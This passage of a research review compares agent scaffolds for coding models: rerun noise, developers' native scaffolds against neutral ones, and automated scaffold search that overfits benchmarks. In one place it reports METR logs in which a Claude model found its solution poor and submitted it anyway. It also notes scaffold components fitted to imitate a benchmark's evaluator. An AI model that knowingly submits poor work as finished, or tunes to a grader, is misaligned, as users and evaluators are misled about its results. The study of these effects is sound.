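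On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. The scaffolds also did not seem to differ reliably in which tasks they solved. When exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of the two rounds of runs, it was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven.

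Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, so the 50 tasks used by Vats and Golev were too few to settle whether an 8-point difference was real. In the grid from Zhang and colleagues, if reruns change 7–13% of outcomes, chance alone would produce an interaction of about 0.8 to 1.4 squared points, compared with the observed 1.8. Chance could not explain that grid's 10-point average gain or the 34-point differences in HAL.

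Some scaffold effects in Liu and Han's study were larger than variation between reruns could explain. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on 445 easier tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

Liu and Han traced much of the Qwen result to a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Yao and colleagues set the limit as high as each model allowed in Harness-Bench, and OpenCode was the best scaffold for the same Qwen model. The different limits may explain why this pairing did poorly in one study and well in the other, but the tasks and software versions also differed.

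Cost also depended on the pairing of scaffold and model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was under 10%.

### Why the studies disagree about models and scaffolds

The studies disagree partly because they compare different kinds of scaffold. HAL mostly compares a scaffold built for one benchmark with a generalist that has to work on all of them. *General Agent Evaluation*, Vats and Golev, Yao and colleagues, and Liu and Han compare general scaffolds with each other. Products such as Claude Code and OpenCode already have the basic tools that coding requires, so a large difference between them is less likely.

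The range of models tested matters at least as much. A study that includes a very weak model will find a large model effect, even if the choice of scaffold makes a large difference for the stronger models. The table shows how sensitive the Harness-Bench results are to this range. It divides the variation in scores, in squared points, in the same way as for the grid from Zhang and colleagues.

| Source of variation | All ten models | Without the two weakest models |
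| --- | --- | --- |
| Model effect | 27.3 | 1.9 |
| Scaffold effect | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Interaction and chance | 19.9 | 2.6 |

Across all ten models, the model effect is nearly five times the scaffold effect. Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two effects are almost equal on the same scaffolds and tasks. Their relative size therefore depends on which models are compared, so neither can be said to matter more for agents in general.

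The studies also measure different outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues measure an agent's accuracy at a given cost, while *General Agent Evaluation* compares performance without holding cost fixed. Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can differ in cost by several times. A buyer with a limited budget and a researcher interested in which tasks an agent can solve could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same runs.

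### Reporting the scaffold along with the score

Zhang and colleagues argue that model comparisons on long tasks are incomplete unless researchers disclose the scaffold, because rankings can change with it. They propose a "Harness Card" listing the tools, context management, retry rules, checks and limits used to produce a score. Researchers could then either run all models under one specified scaffold or deliberately vary the scaffold and report how its effect differs between models. The second approach needs at least two models and two scaffolds. Liu and Han would also rerun the same combination of model and scaffold for every reported difference.

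Using one scaffold for all models makes a comparison easier to interpret, but the scaffold can still favour some models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing scaffolds according to the leaderboard's purpose. A leaderboard meant to predict performance in a particular product should use that product's scaffold. One meant to estimate the most a model can do should report the model's best result from several scaffolds, although this introduces selection bias.

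### What a crossed comparison leaves untested

Running each scaffold on each model can show that a gain depends on the model, but it tests transfer only if developers tuned at least one of the scaffolds in a different setting. HAL compares CORE-Agent with the generalist agent on CORE-Bench Hard, where CORE-Agent's prompts fit the task. It does not run CORE-Agent on SWE-bench, so its results cannot show whether any of the gain would carry over to other work.

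For general-purpose products, it is often unclear which tasks and models the developers used for tuning. Without an original gain to compare with the new one, researchers cannot calculate how much of it was retained. Even if a scaffold helps every model tested, the gains may depend on some feature of the benchmark used for all of them.

Yao and colleagues came closest to testing transfer. They used some of their tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then checked those choices on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. Matching scaffolds to models raised the share of held-out tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using one scaffold for all models. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, so by that measure the advantage of matching almost disappeared on the held-out tasks.

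## Developers' own scaffolds against neutral ones

Some companies that train models also make scaffolds for them, called native scaffolds. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Moonshot, which trains the Kimi models, makes Kimi CLI. Third parties make neutral scaffolds, such as OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, to work with many models. A native scaffold may help only its maker's models, so a gain measured with those models may not transfer to another company's.

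Researchers need four scores on the same tasks to test this. Suppose model A comes from the company that made the native scaffold and model B from a different company:

native advantage = [S(A, native) − S(A, neutral)] − [S(B, native) − S(B, neutral)]

If Codex adds 5 points over a neutral scaffold for both a GPT model and a Claude model, it is the better scaffold and the native advantage is zero. If it adds 5 points only for the GPT model, the whole gain is specific to OpenAI's models. Published comparisons often measure only the gain on the developer's own model.

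### How a model could come to depend on one scaffold

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. If all the attempts use one scaffold, some of those choices will be specific to it, such as the name of the tool that opens a file, the format of an edit, or the point at which to stop and report to the user. In a different scaffold, the same habits could make the model call missing tools or produce malformed edits. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B made 68 calls to a file-reading tool that the Goose scaffold lacks. These calls look like such a habit, although nobody traced them to the model's training.

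Most of what outsiders say about this kind of training is inference. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while also adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, which other companies could not easily copy. They call this speculation and say their data can't show that Anthropic already benefits from it. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an article by the makers of a neutral scaffold called Simple Strands Agent, says more definitely that models prefer particular tools because of their training, but it reports no experiment that isolates the cause.

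OpenAI offers models named after its scaffold, such as GPT-5-Codex, but the name does not show how OpenAI trained them. Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains an open-source coding scaffold, is sure that something makes these models favour Codex's edit format. He suspects that the software serving the models is responsible, since it may restrict their output to valid edits, but he is guessing without inside knowledge.

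A native scaffold could also have an advantage without any special training, because its developer can fit the scaffold to a finished model. A higher score in the native scaffold could therefore come from either the training or the fitting.

### The same bug fix in three edit formats

Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, tested how much one part of the interface matters by changing only the tool that models use to edit files. He took random files from React, a large JavaScript project, and put a small fault in each, such as a swapped operator or a missing check. The model received a description of the fault in plain English, and Bölük compared the finished file with the original. He ran 16 models on 180 tasks, three times each, with three edit formats:

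- **Patch**, the Codex format. The model writes a block of removed and added lines that has to follow OpenAI's own rules.
- **Replace**, the Claude Code format. The model repeats the old text exactly and supplies the new text. The scaffold rejects the edit if a single space is wrong or if the old text occurs more than once in the file.
- **Hashline**, Bölük's own format. Every line that the model reads comes with a short tag calculated from the line's content, and the model names the tags of the lines it wants to change. If the file has changed in the meantime, the tags should no longer match and the scaffold rejects the edit.

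Patch was the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. The most extreme case was Grok Code Fast 1, which solved 6.7% of tasks with patch and 68.3% with hashline. Someone who tested it only with patch would have concluded that it could barely fix simple bugs.

This experiment shows that a format from one company's scaffold can severely impair how other companies' models perform, but it only partly supports the training explanation. Bölük had just invented hashline, so the models had probably not been trained on it, yet it matched or beat replace for most of them. Some formats are probably easier to use. The best format can also differ between models from the same company. Bölük cites results from Aider, another coding scaffold, in which a change of format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the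 same format because it could not reliably write valid edits.

Each of his tasks is little more than one small edit, so his results probably overstate the effect on longer work, where an agent also has to find the fault and can often recover from a failed edit.

### Claude models in Claude Code

The most striking published example of a model doing better with its developer's own scaffold is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Zhang and colleagues report that the model solved 45.9% of the tasks with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

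The first figure matches Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the leaderboard from the benchmark's makers, which lists 45.89% for this model, plus or minus 3.6 points. The second, 55.4%, is much harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026), a page by a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026), a firm that verified a different agent's score on the benchmark, also lists the figure but marks it as self-reported and gives no details of the run.

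Other tests of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a smaller difference. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports 49.8% with Claude Code. Joobandi works for Augment Code, whose own scaffold, Auggie, came first in that test, so this result does not come from a neutral party either. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 51.4% with Terminus-2, a neutral scaffold that gives the model only a command line. It also quotes Anthropic's figure of 51.6%.

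| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source of the result | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent (neutral) | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code (native) | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor (neutral) | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 (neutral) | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Not specified | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS | 51.6% |
| Auggie (neutral) | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code (native) | Self-reported, listed by Quesma | 55.4% |

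Without the 55.4% figure, Claude Code is about 4 points ahead of one neutral scaffold and slightly behind three others. The tests also differed in their computing set-ups and possibly in their time limits, and CAIS blocked ways for agents to look up the official fixes. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but the table doesn't support a native advantage of 9.5 points.

Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which is part of why they suspect that Anthropic's models and scaffold may improve together. However, the result covers only Claude models, so it cannot rule out that Claude Code is a better scaffold for this kind of work with any model.

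### GPT models in Codex

The evidence that models perform better with their developer's own scaffold is stronger for OpenAI. CAIS ran three GPT-5.4 models on SWE-bench Pro with both Terminus-2 and Codex, after applying the same fixes to the benchmark.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain | OpenAI's reported score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 54.4% |
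| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 52.4% |

For the older GPT-5, CAIS reports a gap of 25 points. The last column shows that the gap also depends on who runs the test. The difference between OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 and the Terminus-2 result is 7.2 points, but it was only 4.2 points when CAIS ran both scaffolds itself.

The bare command line did not seem to lower Claude models' scores in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4% that Anthropic reported. The edit format may explain part of the difference. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that GPT models tend to edit code with the patch format and do worse without it, and Terminus-2 has no patch tool. CAIS did not test this explanation by adding a patch tool to Terminus-2, and it did not run Claude models in Codex, so one bracketed term of the formula is missing here too.

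The gain was also much larger for the two small models than for GPT-5.4 itself. This would make sense if Codex mostly compensates for weaknesses that the strongest model has largely overcome, such as trouble editing files through a command line.

### METR's comparison on long tasks

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a plain agent loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one.

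Some readers suspected that neutral scaffolds made models look weaker than they are. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore compares Claude Code with ReAct, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. To judge the role of chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the results lean towards Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

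The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. METR concludes only that the native scaffolds make no huge difference, and its test could easily miss a gain of a few percentage points in tasks solved. METR also checked whether the token budget was limiting Claude Code. Raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

Judging from the logs, the native scaffolds may have done no better partly because developers mostly use Claude Code and Codex with a person checking in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user to respond. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks extra prompting against giving up early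 could help moderately.

METR's result for GPT-5 seems to contradict the 25-point gap that CAIS found for the same model, but the neutral scaffolds were very different. Terminus-2 gives the model a bare command line, while Triframe compares several proposals before every action. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview, another OpenAI model, and its preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5 needs more help than a bare command line provides, and that a third party can supply this help as well as OpenAI can. The tasks also differed, so the choice of neutral scaffold may not fully explain the difference between the two results.

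The test may also have used the wrong model, since GPT-5-Codex could be better than GPT-5 at using Codex. METR considers this plausible but doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon. It had also tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in that line, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds.

### Native scaffolds on HarnessOpt-Bench

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested native scaffolds on an unusual kind of work, in which one model improves the scaffold of a second agent. The first model reads the second agent's code, edits it, tries out versions within a fixed budget and nominates one. The score, g, is the nominated version's improvement over the original agent on held-out tasks, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score. The native scaffold being tested is the one the first model works in while it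 edits. The second agent uses the same model throughout each set of tasks.

Ursekar and colleagues ran five models in their native scaffolds and in OpenCode, twice for each set of tasks. The average was better with OpenCode in 11 of 20 comparisons and with the native scaffold in 9. The table shows g with the native scaffold minus g with OpenCode, so positive numbers mean the native scaffold did better.

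| Model and native scaffold | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | +0.20 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi CLI | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

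The 20 differences average close to zero, but 11 of them exceed the measurement noise that Ursekar and colleagues estimated for each set of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did worse in Claude Code on all four sets, while Kimi K3 did better in Kimi CLI on all four. However, much of Kimi's lead on OfficeQA, which asks questions about documents, comes from one poor run in OpenCode.

Codex's advantage is clearest on GAIA, where the original agent did not work and the first model had to build one. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents answered 49% of the held-out questions when it built them in Codex and 31% when it built them in OpenCode. Codex also beat two other neutral scaffolds, Goose and mini-SWE-agent, with both GPT models. On BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, neither GPT model gained anything from Codex.

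Developers' own scaffolds show large advantages mainly with GPT models and only on some tasks. The study is also limited because Ursekar and colleagues did not run Claude or Kimi models in Codex.

### Using a scaffold with another company's model

According to Morph, the research centre imec ran a small test of two open-weight models on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using the neutral scaffold Pi and two scaffolds that other companies built for their own models, Claude Code and Codex. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks with Claude Code, 31 with Codex and 28 with Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32. Neither company's scaffold did worse than Pi, and the largest difference, five tasks out of 64, could be chance. GPU costs differed more. Running GLM-5.3-Flash with Codex cost about half as much as with either of the other scaffolds.

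These results agree with those of Liu and Han, who also ran other companies' models in Claude Code. Most functions of a product like Claude Code are useful to any capable model, such as running commands, searching files and tracking the work. Failures often come from narrow mismatches, as with patch edits in Bölük's experiment.

Developers can fix many such mismatches without rebuilding the scaffold. Simple Strands Agent uses the same core for all models, and its developers change a few prompts and tool descriptions for each model family. They found that Grok 4.20 made incorrect calls when a single tool both displayed and edited files, and did better with two separate tools. Telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls stopped them from reasoning for too long without checking anything. Gemini and Grok often took the same instruction literally and made empty calls to reach the number,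 so the developers gave them a vaguer one.

A poor first score with a new model is therefore weak evidence that the whole scaffold has failed to transfer. A developer can switch both the elaborate scaffold and the plain one to an edit format and tool names that the model handles well, then measure the gain again. If only the elaborate scaffold gets these changes, their effect will look like part of its gain. The new measurement shows whether the rest of the design is useful to the new model, but not whether the scaffold transfers without further tuning.

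Someone also has to tune the scaffold for every model. Bölük argues that no company will do this for a competitor's models, while contributors to an open-source scaffold use many models and fix the failures they run into. Gundlach and colleagues worry instead that Claude models could become so specialised for Claude Code that a new version performs worse in other companies' scaffolds.

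## Automatically optimised scaffolds moved to new tasks and models

In scaffold search, a program does this tuning by editing a scaffold, testing each version and keeping the best. Developers can then repeat the process for every new model without reading the logs themselves. But the program tests scaffolds only on the tasks used in the search, so several groups have tested finished scaffolds, unchanged, on other benchmarks or with other models. The gains have mostly carried over much better to other models on the same benchmark than to new tasks.

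### One round of scaffold search

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a method from Lin and colleagues, uses GPT-5.4 as the agent that attempts the tasks, the debugger that reads the logs, and the editor that changes the scaffold. The search starts from a bare scaffold whose only tool runs shell commands. Starting from a scaffold already fitted to the benchmark would have made it hard to tell whether a gain came from the search or from the original scaffold.

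The editor can change seven kinds of file. They hold the system prompt, the tools, the tool descriptions, reusable skills, helper agents, a long-term memory and "middleware", which is code that runs between the model's steps. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice with the current scaffold.
2. The program compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits and reverts the edits that did not work.
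3. The debugger works out why each task succeeded or failed, then writes a report on each task and an overview.
4. The editor reads the reports and changes the scaffold. For every edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
5. The program saves the new version for the next round to test.

During the first round, another agent also adds a few skills drawn from public coding agents and the framework's own source code. The editor can later change or delete these skills. The editor cannot change the tests, switch models or raise the reasoning budget, which rules out the crudest ways of raising a score.

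The stated predictions can be compared with test results to measure how well the editor predicts the effects of its changes. About 34% of the tasks it predicted would be fixed did start passing, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. However, it predicted only 11% of the tasks that stopped passing, about twice the rate of random guessing. The search therefore depends on test results to find tasks that a change has broken, and it can find them only among the tasks it runs.

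Pass@1 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% after ten rounds and about 32 hours. OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 71.9% in the same comparison. Lin and colleagues ran the search once and scored the result on the same tasks they had used for the search, so the 7.3-point gain may include some of the selection bias calculated earlier.

To find out where the gain came from, they added the evolved components to the bare scaffold one at a time.

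| Added to the bare scaffold | pass@1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The gains from the three helpful components total 11.1 points when each is used separately, but the combined gain is smaller. Lin and colleagues explain that several of them make the agent recheck its work, which uses up turns on long tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full scaffold 53.3%.

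They also conclude that tools, middleware and memory transfer across tasks and models, whereas written strategy does not. Their ablation can't establish this, because all its results come from Terminal-Bench 2. Some of the components also look fitted to the benchmark's scoring. The middleware makes the agent run a check that imitates the benchmark's evaluator before finishing, and one of the 12 lessons in memory is about the same thing. This is sensible when an automatic test will follow, but many real requests have no evaluator to imitate.

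### From 7.3 points to 0.4

Lin and colleagues then froze the scaffold and ran it on SWE-bench Verified. The bare scaffold solved 75.2% of the 500 tasks and the evolved one 75.6%, a difference of two tasks. The share of the gain retained is

0.4 / 7.3 ≈ 5%

A shortage of unsolved tasks does not explain the smaller gain on SWE-bench. The bare scaffold left 24.8% of tasks unsolved there, not much less than the 30.3% it left on Terminal-Bench. The evolved scaffold closed 24% of the gap to a perfect score on Terminal-Bench but under 2% on SWE-bench.

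Chance could easily produce a difference of two tasks. If rerunning an unchanged scaffold alters 7% of outcomes, in line with what Liu and Han measured, then 35 of the 500 tasks would change, and the number of tasks solved would typically differ by about six (√35) between the two runs. The true effect on SWE-bench could therefore be a gain or loss of a point or two, but a gain of 7.3 points would have been obvious.

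The results for individual projects add little evidence about transfer. Lin and colleagues point to gains on django and sphinx-doc, where they think the work resembles Terminal-Bench, and attribute the losses on scikit-learn, pydata and astropy to noise. But the django gain is about four tasks out of 231, and the sphinx-doc gain is one task, no larger than the losses on pydata and astropy.

The lower token use is better evidence that something transferred. The evolved scaffold used 461,000 tokens per attempt, 12% fewer than the bare one, and used fewer on all seven projects the paper lists. Two other search methods, ACE and Training-Free GRPO, started from the same bare scaffold and also ran on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, their scaffolds scored 0.6 and 1.0 points below the bare one and used 29% and 11% more tokens, because every model call included the text they had learned.

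Lin and colleagues say their results indicate that the scaffold contains "general engineering experience rather than benchmark-specific tuning". That is a reasonable reading of the cost result, a 12% saving with no loss in accuracy, which would be useful to a company that pays per token. But the SWE-bench result gives almost no evidence that the 7.3-point gain in tasks solved is also general.

### The same scaffold with other models

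To support their claim of generality, they also tested models from three other companies. They ran both scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2 with each model, without any further search.

| Model | Bare scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high effort (used in the search) | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
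| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |

The last three models played no part in choosing the scaffold, so lucky runs during the search cannot explain their gains. The scaffold evidently does not depend on behaviour specific to GPT-5.4. But the models were tested on the same 89 tasks used in the search, and a scaffold full of advice about those tasks would help any model.

GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points, about two tasks, at both medium and extra-high reasoning effort. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the step and time limits, which had been fitted to high effort. At extra-high effort, for instance, more attempts run out of time and count as failures. Some of the original 7.3-point gain may also have been luck. Lin and colleagues consider the dependence on these limits a weakness of the transfer test, since a new model's gain reflects how well both the scaffold and the limits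 suit it.

In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested transfer across models, but on held-out tasks. Their system keeps a record of past successes and failures, and for each new task it retrieves similar cases and adapts the scaffold accordingly. They searched with GPT-5.3-Codex on about 80% of Terminal-Bench and tested on the other 18 tasks, where the score rose from 72.2% to 80.6%. The six other models they tried also improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 points.

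The average gain for those six models is 10.0 points. The paper reports 9.8 because it also counts the model used in the search. GLM-5 gained 23.3 points, and without it the average falls to 7.4. With 18 tasks, each task is worth 5.6 points, so several of these gains, which are averaged over repeated runs, amount to one or two tasks. Huang and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges and say the results need confirming on larger sets. The consistent direction of the gains is encouraging, although the benchmark again stayed the same.

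Their results on other benchmarks are much weaker. They took three scaffolds, one tuned on Terminal-Bench, one on a finance benchmark and one on a set of programming problems, and ran each on six new benchmarks with GPT-5.3-Codex. Of the 18 scores, eight rose, nine did not change and one fell. Two of the six benchmarks had little or no room for improvement, with starting scores of 94.7% and 100%. On SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold tuned on Terminal-Bench raised the score from 70.6% to 76.5%, while the other two made no difference. These scores equal 12/17 and 13/17, so the whole gain could be one task.

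Some systems avoid the problem by never moving a finished scaffold. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts every task from the same basic scaffold and improves it during the task, without access to the right answer. An editing model proposes two changes, runs the agent with each, compares the two runs and combines whatever seemed to work. One round of this raised scores with both GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on three benchmarks of professional work, by up to 11.5 points.

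This shows that the procedure works with two models, but not that a scaffold built for one works with the other. The default editor is a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge of the work. The system also builds a library of earlier scaffolds and lessons that can be reused on new tasks. Xu and colleagues report that a library built on one benchmark, JobBench, improved performance on another, WorkBuddy-Bench.

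### Meta-Harness on unseen datasets

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found clearer transfer to new tasks, though the tasks were simpler than most agent work. Its search method gives a coding agent the code, scores and full logs of every earlier scaffold and lets the agent decide what to read. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds.

In one experiment, a model sees labelled examples one at a time and then labels new texts. The scaffold determines what to store and which examples to show the model. Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds using three datasets, in which the model had to predict criminal charges, diseases or the ingredients of a chemical reaction. On held-out examples from these datasets, the best scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a gain of 7.7 points. On nine datasets that the search had never used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2%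 for ACE, a gain of 2.9 points.

The scaffold's gain over ACE thus fell to 2.9 points on the new datasets, or 38% of the original gain, but these datasets were also much easier, which left less room for improvement. The scaffold made 10% fewer errors than ACE on the new datasets, nearly matching the 13% reduction on the old ones. It had or tied for the highest score on six of the nine new datasets. A good rule for choosing examples seems to work for many kinds of text, perhaps because the task format hardly changes between datasets.

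A second experiment tested a scaffold on new problems and new models at once. The scaffold searches a collection of at least 500,000 solved maths problems and shows the model a few that resemble the one it has to solve. Lee and colleagues developed it on 250 olympiad problems with the model GPT-OSS-20B, then tested it on 200 others. Across five models, accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 points, from 34.1% without retrieved examples. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out in the paper's abstract, but one is GPT-OSS-20B. That model gained 3.0 points, and the other four gained between 1.6 and 8.7.

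Most of this improvement came simply from having retrieved examples. BM25, a standard keyword search, gained 3.4 points without any search over scaffolds. Someone already using keyword search would therefore gain only another 1.3 points by switching to the optimised version.

On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a scaffold and to score it. Their scaffold reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the best hand-made scaffold they started from. They justify the overlap by saying that the benchmark is small and expensive, so a split would weaken the search, and that other developers also tune on it. They also checked the code for text copied from particular tasks. This check can catch memorised answers but would miss general advice that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

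### Searching on 45 tasks and testing on 34

Wang and colleagues did split the benchmark, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting scaffolds and 34 for the final test. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version with 28 of the 89 tasks repaired. They ran AHE separately with three models, each time starting from the bare scaffold that Lin and colleagues had used.

| Model | Bare scaffold, held-out tasks | Evolved scaffold, held-out tasks | Gain |
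| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

Each score averages two runs of 34 tasks, so the changes for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each amount to about one attempt out of 68.

When Wang and colleagues used all 89 tasks for both the search and the scoring, average pass@1 rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Because this gain was so small, the flat result on held-out tasks mostly suggests that the search failed to find a better scaffold. Wang and colleagues infer instead that the search had found shortcuts for its own tasks and was prone to severe overfitting, which would be convincing if the gain on those tasks had been large.

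The test is also too small to rule out a modest gain. If a third of the 34 tasks are coin flips, as in the earlier example, chance gives each model's score a standard error of about 3.5 points. For the average difference between the two scaffolds across three models, it is

3.5 × √2 / √3 ≈ 2.9 points

A true gain of 7 points would probably have shown up, whereas one of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

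Defenders of AHE could also object that this was not quite the method Lin and colleagues had tested. Wang and colleagues switched off the agent that adds skills during the first round because they think it imports scaffolds already tuned for the benchmark. Lin and colleagues say it supplies a few general skills with no special protection. If the original gain depended on those imports, less of it came from the search itself. But a developer who wants a good scaffold has no reason to leave out useful ideas from elsewhere.

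The search also tested only five versions, half as many rounds as in the original, and ran each task once per version instead of at least twice. Its results were therefore noisier, and it had only 45 tasks to learn from. A longer search might have found more improvements, but it would also have had more chances to overfit to those 45 tasks.

Another explanation, which Wang and colleagues suggest, is that a shell and a short prompt may already be enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve on this benchmark, in which case the remaining failures would come from the model. In one of their experiments, GPT-5.4 with the bare scaffold scored 75.9%, compared with 69.7% in the original study on the unrepaired tasks. They did find large gains in long games, where there was more room for improvement, by revising the scaffold separately for each game.

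The starting point matters in other studies too. For example, the large GAIA gains on HarnessOpt-Bench came mostly from getting a broken agent to run, so they are weak evidence that a search can improve a scaffold that already works.

### Five attempts against one better scaffold

Wang and colleagues also compared AHE with revising the scaffold separately for each task, and with the two simpler baselines described earlier, independent attempts and repeated revision with the bare scaffold. Each method was limited to five attempts per task. The table shows averages for the three models on all 89 tasks.

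| Method | No tests available, pass@1 | Tests available, pass@1 | Tests available, pass@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt, bare scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold search (AHE) | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

The comparison of 82.0% with 69.7% unfairly favours the method with independent attempts. When tests are available, that method submits any attempt that passes them, so its "pass@1" is the same as its pass@5, and the two reported figures are identical. The evolved scaffold's 69.7% is the success rate of a single attempt, with no tests to pick the answer. When both methods get five attempts, the gap shrinks to three points, and with GPT-5.4 the scaffold search is slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 87.1%.

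People with a new task usually don't have the tests that will judge the answer, so the first column is closer to real use. In that column, the model itself picks the best of its five attempts, and accuracy still rises by 4.1 points. But AHE, which is designed to use tests to guide its search, had none in this setting either. With GPT-5.4, its changes to the scaffold lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

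A fairer comparison would let the search use tests on one set of tasks, then compare the finished scaffold with five self-judged attempts on another set. Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison. The closest figures are 69.7% for the scaffold evolved with tests and 72.3% for the self-judged attempts, even though the scaffold had the advantage of being scored on the same tasks used in its search. On this evidence, a developer with a fixed budget and only these 89 tasks to solve would do better to try each task several times than to search for a scaffold.

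The answer could change for a developer with many more tasks. Testing five versions on 89 tasks takes 445 attempts, after which the new scaffold needs only one attempt per task. With 1,000 further tasks, the total is 1,445 attempts, plus the debugging and editing, compared with 5,000 for five attempts at each task. A search can therefore be worthwhile even with a smaller gain, provided that the gain extends to tasks outside the search, which it did not in the held-out test.

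### Searching for questions instead of corrections

A later method takes overfitting as its starting point. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, write the effect of a new scaffold as

gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

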